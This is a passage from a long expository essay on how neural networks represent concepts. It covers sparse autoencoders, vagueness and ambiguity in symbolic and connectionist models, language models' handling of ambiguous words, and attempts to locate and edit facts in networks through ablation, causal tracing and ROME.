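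Neither coordinate means much alone, since the first is 0 for both April and October. The smallest meaningful component is the plane that contains the circle. An ordinary autoencoder is likely to miss this because its training penalises total activation. Suppose its only directions in the plane are those for January, April, July and October. February, at 30 degrees, is then 0.87 of January plus 0.5 of April, for a total activation of 1.37. With its own direction, February would need a total of only 1. The penalty therefore favours twelve separate features. A list of those features does not show that they form a ring, but the angles between their directions do, so part of what the network represents here is in the relations between directions.

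Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is clearly true, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

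Defenders can reply that an apparent exception sometimes disappears when researchers look for a different feature. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed not to represent the board linearly, because linear tests could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tested whether pieces belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and reached 99% accuracy. This was a real discovery about the network, but if researchers may always redefine the features until they find directions, the hypothesis stops making predictions. Circles are a better reason to broaden the feature view than to defend its original form, and some newer autoencoders look for planes and curved surfaces as well as directions.

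### Weak results on practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks. For example, a linear classifier trained on the original activations was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey of 138 studies contains similar results. One test scored methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, and also scored whether the answers were relevant. A method that used autoencoder features scored 42.3, while a much simpler method scored 84.5. The simpler method makes a vector for the language from average activations, as Cowley and colleagues did for their concepts, and adds it to the model's own activations. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.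 In text classification, the advantage some studies had found for autoencoder features shrank once researchers compared them with stronger alternatives.

These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against the feature view. The simple method that performed best also adds a direction in activation space, and a linear classifier uses one too. Autoencoders had the harder task of finding directions without a specified target. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend simpler methods when the target is already known, and autoencoders when researchers want a reusable vocabulary for discovering things they had not thought to test.

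Even for discovery, features can be hard to work with, because a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes an attempt to average the model's activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 (the correct answer is 88). The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole message 77% of the time. But it could pick the right message out of ten only 74% of the time from the averaged features, compared with 95% from the ordinary ones, which often recorded particular words.

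## Can distributed representations handle indeterminate meaning that symbols cannot?

A feature can be active to any degree, and an activation pattern can lie anywhere between two others, whereas a classical symbol is either present or absent. Many connectionists concluded that distributed representations are better suited to indeterminate meaning, which no sharp definition fits. Stronger versions of the argument, on which symbols cannot handle such meaning at all, are false if taken literally, but some weaker claims behind them are harder to dismiss.

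### Tall people, river banks and cups of coffee

"Tall" is vague. It has one meaning, but some people are borderline cases, neither clearly tall nor clearly not. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, the edge of a river and a business that keeps money. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that a word can be both vague and ambiguous. "Harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and even if we settle on emotional harm, some cases will be borderline.

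What a word means can also depend on context. Coffee in a cup is a hot liquid, but coffee in a can is dry and coffee on a tree is fruit. The same is true of "tall". In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a babysitter says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall, is quite tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, whose average height is 102 to 109 cm, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Knowing which comparison she has in mind does not make the word precise, since there is no exact height at which a five-year-old becomes tall.

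### Taking the cup away from the coffee

The best-known argument that networks handle context better came from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism. In a 1984 debate, he suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), carried out the subtraction on an imaginary network. The pattern for a cup with coffee includes units for an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid touching porcelain, and a burnt smell. Subtracting the pattern for the empty cup removes the container unit and leaves the others.

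What remains represents coffee only as it is in a cup. Starting from a can or a tree would leave a different representation of coffee. The table shows how the three results might compare, using invented features for the can and the tree.

| Feature | From a cup | From a can | From a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
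| Small seeds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red skin | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity of the cup and can patterns is 0.41, and that of the can and tree patterns is 0.50. The cup and tree patterns have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. Smolensky describes such a set of patterns as having a family resemblance, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature that makes them all games. They resemble each other as relatives do, with one pair sharing a nose and another a way of walking. The philosopher Stephen Mills argued in 1993 that connectionism could explain the facts about language that Wittgenstein had described, including that words with soft boundaries still work, as in the instruction "Stand roughly there."

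Smolensky concludes that symbols and patterns carry context in different places. In the phrase "cup with coffee", the context of the word "coffee" is the surrounding words, and the word itself is the same as in "can with coffee". In a network, the context is inside the pattern for coffee, because the context changes which units are active. The pattern for cup with coffee also divides only approximately into a cup part and a coffee part, because a feature such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither alone.

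This gives up an inference that symbols provide automatically. A symbol system can infer "there is coffee on the table" from "there is a cup with coffee on the table" because the same token, "coffee", appears in both sentences. Smolensky replies that overlap between the patterns can support nearly the same inferences. That works for the coffee in a cup and in a can, which both smell of coffee, but not for the coffee in a cup and on a tree. Something else has to connect those two, such as the word "coffee" or knowledge of how people make the drink.

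McCoy and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS suggest a compromise. The parts in their equation were reusable, like symbols, but each word's part had to include the words before it, so the part itself contained some of the context.

### A bedroom with a sofa

The coffee network was imaginary, but two years earlier Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues had built a real network that represented general knowledge about rooms, described in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986). Psychologists call this kind of knowledge, such as what a kitchen usually contains, a "schema". Earlier computer models stored each schema as a form with slots and default values, and their designers had to decide in advance what belonged to the schema and what could vary.

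To get their data, Rumelhart and colleagues asked two people to imagine an office, a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and to say which of 40 descriptors applied to each. The descriptors included "oven", "sofa", "window" and five sizes from "very small" to "very large". Repeating this produced 80 descriptions. The network has one unit per descriptor, and the weight between two units is

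*w* = ln [(both × neither) / (only the first × only the second)]

where each term is the proportion of rooms in which that happens. Suppose that, of the 80 rooms, 15 have both an oven and a sink, 60 have neither, 2 have only an oven and 3 have only a sink. The weight is then ln(900/6), or about 5.0, so each of the two units strongly encourages the other. If two things appear together once, are both missing from 40 rooms, and appear without each other in 20 and 19, the weight is about −2.3.

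The researchers fixed one or two units at 1 and let the others change one at a time. A unit's activation rises if its total input is positive and falls if it is negative. Each change improves the overall fit between the activations and the weights, so the network eventually reaches a state that no small change can improve. Forty units that can each be on or off have about a trillion possible states, but when the researchers fixed the ceiling and one other descriptor, the network settled into only five, one for each type of room. When the other descriptor was an oven, for example, the units for a sink, a refrigerator and a small room size turned on first, followed by those for a toaster, a cupboard and a coffee pot.

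Then they fixed both "bed" and "sofa". The usual bedroom is medium-sized and has no sofa, while the usual living room is very large and has no bed. The network settled on a large room with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, which Rumelhart and colleagues described as a large, fancy bedroom. Nobody had stored a schema for such a room. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that a schema, like any other pattern, exists only while the network is producing it. They added that Hofstadter's idea of active symbols is essentially the same view.

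This is a good demonstration of flexibility, but weaker evidence for distributed representation than it appears. Rooms are patterns over many units, but each piece of furniture has its own unit, so "oven" is as discrete as it would be in a list. Rumelhart and colleagues say that in a more realistic network, a television would also be a pattern. The weights come from a formula in probability theory that anyone could apply to a table of counts without using a network. The researchers also altered the data slightly to bring out some of their points.

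Their network for the Necker cube shows how the same method deals with ambiguity. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as facing left or right. The network has eight units for each reading, one per corner. Units for the same reading support each other, and rival units suppress each other. Of 65,536 possible states, the network almost always ends in one of two, with every unit for one reading on and every unit for the other off. It therefore resolves the ambiguity by settling on one reading, and keeps no trace of the other. If the input is strong, however, it occasionally settles on an impossible cube with two front faces.

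### Degrees, thresholds and probabilities

Logicians and linguists had already studied vagueness. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. If "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.5, so is "Ann is not tall". Under the usual rule, an "and" sentence is only as true as its less true part, so "Ann is tall and not tall" is also true to degree 0.5. Many philosophers find this unacceptable because the sentence looks like a contradiction.

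Supervaluation avoids the problem by considering every reasonable way to draw a sharp line between the tall and the rest. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) explains that a statement is "supertrue" if it is true wherever we draw the line and "superfalse" if it is false wherever we draw it. "Ann is tall" is neither, while "Ann is tall and not tall" is superfalse, as it should be. Awkwardly, though, "there is an exact height at which people become tall" is supertrue, because every way of drawing the line sets such a height.

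A third approach treats the position of the line as uncertain. Suppose the threshold for "tall" among men follows a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm then counts as tall with probability 0.16, one of 180 cm with probability 0.5, and one of 185 cm with probability 0.84. To apply the word to five-year-olds, we move the curve. The 2025 paper does something similar for vague expressions of time. It separates the effect of the expression from the effect of the event type, so the same expression can cover a longer period for a wedding than for a meal.

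All these theories keep a discrete symbol for the concept and attach something graded to it. Smolensky knew this was possible, but he objected that a symbolic theorist has to add each kind of softness by hand, whereas a network has it from the start.

### Copycat and the stretching of concepts

People also stretch words to cover new cases. In an essay on analogy, Hofstadter uses the word "shadow" as an example. The dry land behind a mountain range is in a rain shadow, the green patch under a tree after a snowfall could be called a snow shadow, and a young swimmer can compete in the shadow of her mother, who swam in the Olympics. Hofstadter sees no sharp line between ordinary and novel uses, and concludes that a concept is "a package of analogies". A definition that listed the permitted kinds of shadow would leave out uses that people had not yet thought of.

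Copycat, a program built by Hofstadter and Mitchell, shows that discrete concepts can stretch like this. In one puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the program has to change *xyz* in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after *z*, and the program doesn't allow a return to *a*. Copycat often replaces the rightmost letter with *d* instead, which gives *xyd*. Sometimes it finds a more elegant answer, *wyz*, by changing "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "next letter" to "previous letter".

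It can do this because its concepts form a network in which each has an activation and lies at some distance from the others. Many small procedures search the strings for patterns, and which one runs next is partly random. When one detects that *a* is the first letter of the alphabet and *z* the last, the concept "opposite" becomes active. This shortens the distance between opposite concepts, so "leftmost" can more easily replace "rightmost".

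In Copycat, each concept has its own node, as in a local code, and the programmers chose all the concepts. The fluidity comes from activations and distances between concepts that change during a run. It is debatable whether Copycat counts as a symbolic program, since spreading activation is a typical connectionist idea. But its concepts are not distributed patterns over shared units, so fluid behaviour does not require such patterns. This evidence is limited, though, because Copycat handles only a few dozen concepts in a tiny world of letters.

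### Whether "cannot" is true

The networks described so far ran on digital computers, which store weights and activations as binary digits and change them by fixed rules. A symbol system can therefore do whatever these networks do with rooms or coffee. Smolensky concedes that discrete and continuous machines can simulate each other. Even if quantities in a brain vary continuously, a digital copy can approximate them as accurately as anyone likes, and language models work well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

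Some symbols that stand for whole concepts can handle indeterminate meaning. The threshold model has a symbol for "tall" and handles borderline cases, and Copycat has one for "rightmost" and handles unusual uses. These examples count against the claim that symbols cannot handle such meaning, even when the claim is limited to symbols for whole concepts. That limit makes the claim fairer because it excludes the symbols a computer uses to simulate a network, which stand for activations such as 0.41 and not for concepts such as coffee. Defining a symbol as something that has no degrees and never changes with context would make the claim true, but only by definition, so it would tell us nothing about minds or machines.

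A better argument for distributed representations is that they don't need a separate stored entry for every meaning. Suppose 1,000 nouns can each appear in 1,000 settings. A dictionary with an entry for each noun in each setting would need a million entries, whereas a network can produce the right pattern when the setting comes up. A symbolic program could also calculate these meanings by rule, but somebody would have to discover the rules.

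Learning is therefore the strongest point in the connectionists' favour. Language models trained to predict text have learned how thousands of words change meaning with context, and no hand-written symbolic system has a comparable range. This is an advantage in acquiring such knowledge, but it does not show that trained networks contain nothing like symbols.

Smolensky emphasizes the level of description more. He thinks the most powerful account of a network uses continuous mathematics, and that discrete concepts appear only as an approximation at a higher level. The room network fits this fairly well. As it settles, its activations pass through values between 0 and 1, yet we can predict most of its final states by describing it in terms of five kinds of room. This description fails when the room has both a bed and a sofa, and then we have to look at the weights.

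John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was not persuaded that connectionism had made machines much less brittle. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), he objects that it addresses only one kind of brittleness and leaves machines without "elaboration tolerance", his term for the ability to take in a new fact without rebuilding what is already there. If a landlord bans sofas from bedrooms, a symbolic program needs one more sentence. The room network cannot take in that sentence, so a programmer would have to alter its weights. This was a serious weakness in 1988, but a current language model can follow the landlord's rule if a user states it, without any change to its weights.

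### A millimetre at a time

Graded activation might still seem to have a special advantage with the sorites paradox. A man of 200 cm is tall, and anyone only a millimetre shorter than a tall man is surely tall too. Repeating this step 500 times leads to the conclusion that a man of 150 cm is tall.

Suppose a network has a unit for "tall" whose activation for a man of *h* centimetres is 1/(1 + e^(−(*h* − 180)/2)). The activation is almost 1 at 200 cm, exactly 0.5 at 180 cm, and almost 0 at 150 cm. A one-millimetre difference in height changes the activation by at most 0.0125, which plausibly explains why each step in the argument seems harmless.

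However, the network may have to use the activation to produce an output, such as a yes or no answer. If it answers yes whenever the activation is at least 0.5, it classifies a man of 180.0 cm as tall but not one of 179.9 cm, whose activation is 0.4875, so the boundary returns at the 201st step. A network that settles has the same problem. If we slowly strengthen the evidence for a sofa and weaken the evidence for a bed, at some point a tiny change will make the room network settle into a different final state.

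The network could instead say "tall" with a probability equal to its activation, which would be 48.75% for the man of 179.9 cm. Its answers would then have no boundary, but there would still be one between men who are definitely tall and the rest. If "definitely tall" means an activation above 0.9, that boundary is at about 184.4 cm and is just as sharp. An activation of 0.4875 is also far more exact than people's use of the word.

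Fuzzy logic has these difficulties too, so they do not favour symbols in general. But the threshold model, which can be written entirely in symbols, explains the paradox at least as well as the network. The chance that the threshold lies within any given millimetre is at most 0.8%, so each step is almost certainly right. Over 500 steps these small chances add up to nearly 100%, so at least one step is almost certainly wrong.

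### Quantum-like models

A minority of researchers think that both fuzzy and ordinary probabilistic models leave out something about context, so they use the mathematics of quantum theory instead. Most of them do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In their models, a person's state of mind is a vector, and giving an answer to a question moves the vector onto the direction for that answer. The probability of the answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the original vector and that direction.

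The order of questions then matters. Suppose a person's state points at 0 degrees, "yes" to question A is at 30 degrees, and "yes" to question B is at 60 degrees. The probability of saying yes to A and then to B is cos² 30° × cos² 30°, or 0.56. In the reverse order it is cos² 60° × cos² 30°, or 0.19. People do answer survey questions differently when the order changes. An ordinary probabilistic model can allow for this by letting the first question change the person's state, but it doesn't determine how much the state changes.

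The quantum-like model makes a more specific prediction, that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions will be the same whichever question comes first. In the example, that share is 0.25 in both orders. Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues reported in 2014 that about 70 American surveys fitted this prediction well. This is an achievement for a theory of context effects in judgement, but it adds less to the argument about symbols, because an ordinary computer can do the calculation with one line of code.

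### "Bank" in three language models

Researchers can see how context affects a word's representation by following the word's pattern through the layers of a language model. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They used words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words that have acquired a related meaning, such as "mouse" for a computer device. They compared each word's pattern in two sentences where the word has different meanings.

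In all three models, the two patterns moved apart and then partly came back together. In Qwen, the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the patterns for a word like "bank" was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. Meanwhile, the model's next-word predictions kept diverging. Words like "mouse" behaved the same way. The distance between late patterns therefore understates a difference in meaning that affects the model's predictions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer meaning from distances, as the relational view suggests.

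Scott and colleagues also copied a word's pattern from one sentence into the corresponding place in the other. When they did this in the middle layers, 66–79% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the source sentence, compared with 23–34% in the early layers. About 95% matched in the late layers, but this was expected because the models calculate their prediction almost directly from those patterns.

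Part of the distance measured in the experiment may come from an ambiguous word's different neighbours rather than its different meanings. These models read from left to right, so the pattern for a word reflects only what came before it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", one of the test sentences, "river" comes too late to affect "bank". The researchers checked that word order alone could not explain their results. In the middle layers of Llama, the distance was 0.55 for the ambiguous words but only 0.22 for words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". However, those two sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences about banks do not.

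The results fit Smolensky's idea that context is part of a pattern, but they leave open whether that context can fix what a word in a model's output means. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that when a speaker calls Malik "tall", the speaker's intention normally settles whom Malik is being compared with. It claims that language models have no such intentions, so what they say is indeterminate. The paper makes an exception for outputs that take their context from a user's prompt. Most outputs answer a prompt, so this exception may cover most of what models write.

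### Two readings at once

The Necker cube network had to settle on one reading, but a language model can benefit from keeping several, because it has to predict the next word before the text shows which reading is right. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" might be what the politician signed, or it might begin a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill became law". Psychologists call sentences that encourage the wrong reading "garden path" sentences.

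Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for both readings in Pythia-70m, a very small model. They found features for the objects of verbs, which support the first reading, and features for subjects, which support the second. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. Turning the object features off and the subject features up reversed the model's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

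So the model's pattern seems to hold both readings, with more weight on one. The features only partly explain how it does this. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. *Priors in Time* (2025) gives another reason for caution about the method. It found that the features of ordinary autoencoders changed greatly between garden path sentences and matched controls, even where the grammatical relation between the words was the same.

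Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A model can have both readings active without representing that they conflict. They gave a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model answered 71–83% of these questions correctly, but it used almost none of the features that had tracked the two readings.

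An explicit list of readings can also handle indeterminate meaning. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used a neural network that builds grammatical trees as it reads and keeps up to a chosen number of them, from 1 to 1,000. It averages the trees' predictions, weighting each by the tree's probability. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", the tree in which she feeds the lamb has probability 0.9 and gives "was" a probability of 0.001. The tree in which somebody feeds lamb to her has probability 0.1 and gives "was" a probability of 0.3. If the network keeps both trees, the probability of "was" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.031. If it keeps only the first, the probability is 0.001.

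Timkey and colleagues tested whether people struggle with sentences that initially suggest the wrong reading because they track fewer possible readings than models do. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the part that reveals the correct reading, but GPT-2's predictions account for only about 8 milliseconds of that delay. Tracking fewer readings increased the predicted delay, but it was still far too small. People apparently do something else when they discover a mistake, such as going back to work out the sentence again.

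The method matters more to the dispute about symbols than the result does, because it represents uncertainty as weights attached to discrete trees. But the number of possible trees soon becomes enormous, so the program has to discard most of them. GPT-2 doesn't keep a list of trees, but researchers can't easily see or control how many readings it represents.

### Guessing or asking

Language models apparently contain information about ambiguity that does not reach their answers. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on part of AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset of sentence pairs in which the reader's interpretation determines whether one sentence follows from the other. The models reported an ambiguity in 0% to 21% of cases. Yet *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that simple linear tests on models' internal layers could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones.

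Later models do much better when told to look for ambiguities. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of its business problems and asked models to find exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.956 out of 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.922, GPT-5.1 0.878 and DeepSeek 3.2 0.833.

Without that instruction, they still tend to guess. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave ambiguous requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and had a program play a user who intended one reading. On general-knowledge questions, only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and unnecessary questions. The test turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 readings, so a system that silently gave one valid answer to each question would match the user about 31% of the time. Both scores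 are almost exactly at that rate, so they are little evidence of whether the models had noticed the other readings.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguities cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but raised its repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. A more careful prompt raised the share of trouble-free conversations to 39.5%. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings with an answer to each, instead of guessing or asking. These models covered more of the valid answers than the alternatives they tested.

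A reader has to know enough to notice an ambiguity. For example, someone who doesn't know that there are two films called *The Jungle Book* will see only one possible answer to a question about the film. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) concludes that ambiguity depends on the model as well as the question, and finds that more capable models tend to recognise more of it.

People often find one reading only somewhat more plausible than the other. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a competition built on such cases. Five people read each short story and rated from 1 to 5 how plausible a given meaning of an ambiguous word was, and systems had to predict the average rating. According to *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), GPT-4o achieved a rank correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings when it followed a structured prompt. This shows that a network can reproduce graded judgements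 fairly well, although GPT-4o was following explicit rules in the prompt for combining its ratings of separate parts of the story.

There is less evidence on vagueness. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on words such as "few" and "many", and found that their agreement with human judgements depended on the testing method. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, turn words like "slightly" into numerical adjustments. The model's numbers roughly separated weak words from strong ones but did not reflect finer distinctions. When the model was given the current setting, that setting affected the number more than the word did. The study has no human results for comparison yet, and people may not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" very consistently either.

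## Can a piece of knowledge be located in a network?

If a network keeps a piece of knowledge in one part, removing that part should remove the knowledge and leave everything else intact. Researchers can test this, and the views described so far imply different results. In a local code, deleting a unit erases one item. In superposed storage, as in the small memory for the rose and the steak, deleting a weight typically weakens several items and erases none. On the feature view, deleting a unit damages several unrelated features, while deleting a feature's direction removes only that feature. On Hofstadter's account, losing scattered neurons makes little difference unless the loss disrupts the organisation of the whole.

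### Lesioned rats and selective neurons

Psychologists tried to locate knowledge in brains before researchers tried it in artificial networks. In the 1920s, Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, destroyed part of each rat's cortex and tested the rats again. Their performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had destroyed and very little on where. These results fit distributed storage, but they also fit a brain that keeps several records of the same route in different places. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the feel of its own movements, and if it loses one of these, it can use the others.

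Recordings from single human neurons, however, seem to suggest that a piece of knowledge can be located in one cell. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to photographs of almost nobody else. Another responded to Halle Berry, and even to her written name.

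The researchers themselves argued in 2008 that the brain does not represent each person with a single neuron. They had sampled a tiny fraction of the neurons in the region and shown each patient only about a hundred pictures. If a single neuron stood for Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it, so many neurons must respond to her. By the same reasoning, each of those neurons probably responds to many things the patient was never shown. The recordings also do not show what the patients would have lost without these neurons, because the researchers did not remove any.

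### What removing a part can show

Researchers can delete any part of an artificial network and put it back, but the results of deleting it can still mislead. Suppose an output unit adds the activations of two other units and reports a cat when the total is at least 1.5. The first unit's activation is 1 for pictures of cats and 0 for other pictures, and the second unit's activation is always 1. Deleting the second unit stops the network from ever reporting a cat, but that unit carries no information about cats because its activation is the same for every picture.

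A deletion that has no effect can mislead too. Suppose two units each output 1 for cats, and the output unit needs a total of 0.5 to detect a cat. Deleting either unit leaves a total of 1, so the network still detects the cat. Someone who tests the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although deleting both makes the network fail to detect every cat.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units in an image classifier matter most to its performance. To measure a unit's selectivity, they took its average activation for the class that activated it most, subtracted its average for all other classes, and divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then fixed units at zero, one at a time, and measured how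 much performance fell.

In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they deleted units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. A network's reliance on single units therefore comes partly from what it learned, not just from its design.

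Overall accuracy can hide a loss of accuracy on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a unit tends to harm a few classes, and that units are more specialised in this way than random directions are. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that the affected class is not always the one the unit responds to most, and that gains on other classes can cancel out the loss.

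Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. The networks did not need selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them perform worse. A network can evidently do the same task with or without units that seem to represent particular classes.

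### Tracing the Space Needle

A class such as "cat" covers thousands of images, whereas a single fact might occupy a smaller place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
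2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model miss the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation pattern, at one word and one layer, and check how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one pattern in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

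They then tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a "key", the pattern for a subject, into a "value", a pattern that leads to facts about it. To replace an old value with a new one, it adds a single outer product to the matrix. In a simplified form, the new matrix is

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *W* is the old matrix, *k* is the subject's key and *v* is the new value. Take a made-up memory whose matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The value (1, 0) stands for Seattle and (0, 1) for Paris. Moving the Space Needle to Paris changes the rows to (0, 0) and (1, 0).

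| Subject and key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Eiffel Tower (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1) |

Placing the Space Needle in Paris changed all four weights. The network still places the Eiffel Tower where it did before, because the Eiffel Tower's key is orthogonal to the Space Needle's. The Seattle market's key overlaps with the Space Needle's, so the network now places the market in Paris too. ROME reduces such side effects by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

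In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model still preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4%.

The edited item is narrow. Changing the city a model gives for the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that answer requires a second edit.

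### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at nine layers. If editing works by changing the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing gives the strongest signal.

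The tracing signal did not predict how successful an edit would be. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages are less striking than they seem, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. In these tests, success varied more for reasons other than the layer, yet tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

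They suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may still correctly show where a model's activations carry a fact, but the result undermines the use of a successful edit as proof of where the fact was.

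### Edits that change a word but not a belief

More recent tests cast doubt on whether these edits change a fact at all. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods in the tradition of ROME on two newer models. In one example, they edited a model to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

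On one standard dataset, the edited Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary prompts, but also to 67–77% of negated ones. When the researchers edited the model with a negated sentence ("is not English") and then asked the ordinary question, it answered "English" in 76–86% of cases. The edits seem to have linked a name to a word, largely regardless of what the sentence said about them.

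The negation result was weaker on another dataset, where the same model gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. Unedited language models can also mishandle "not", which may explain part of the effect.

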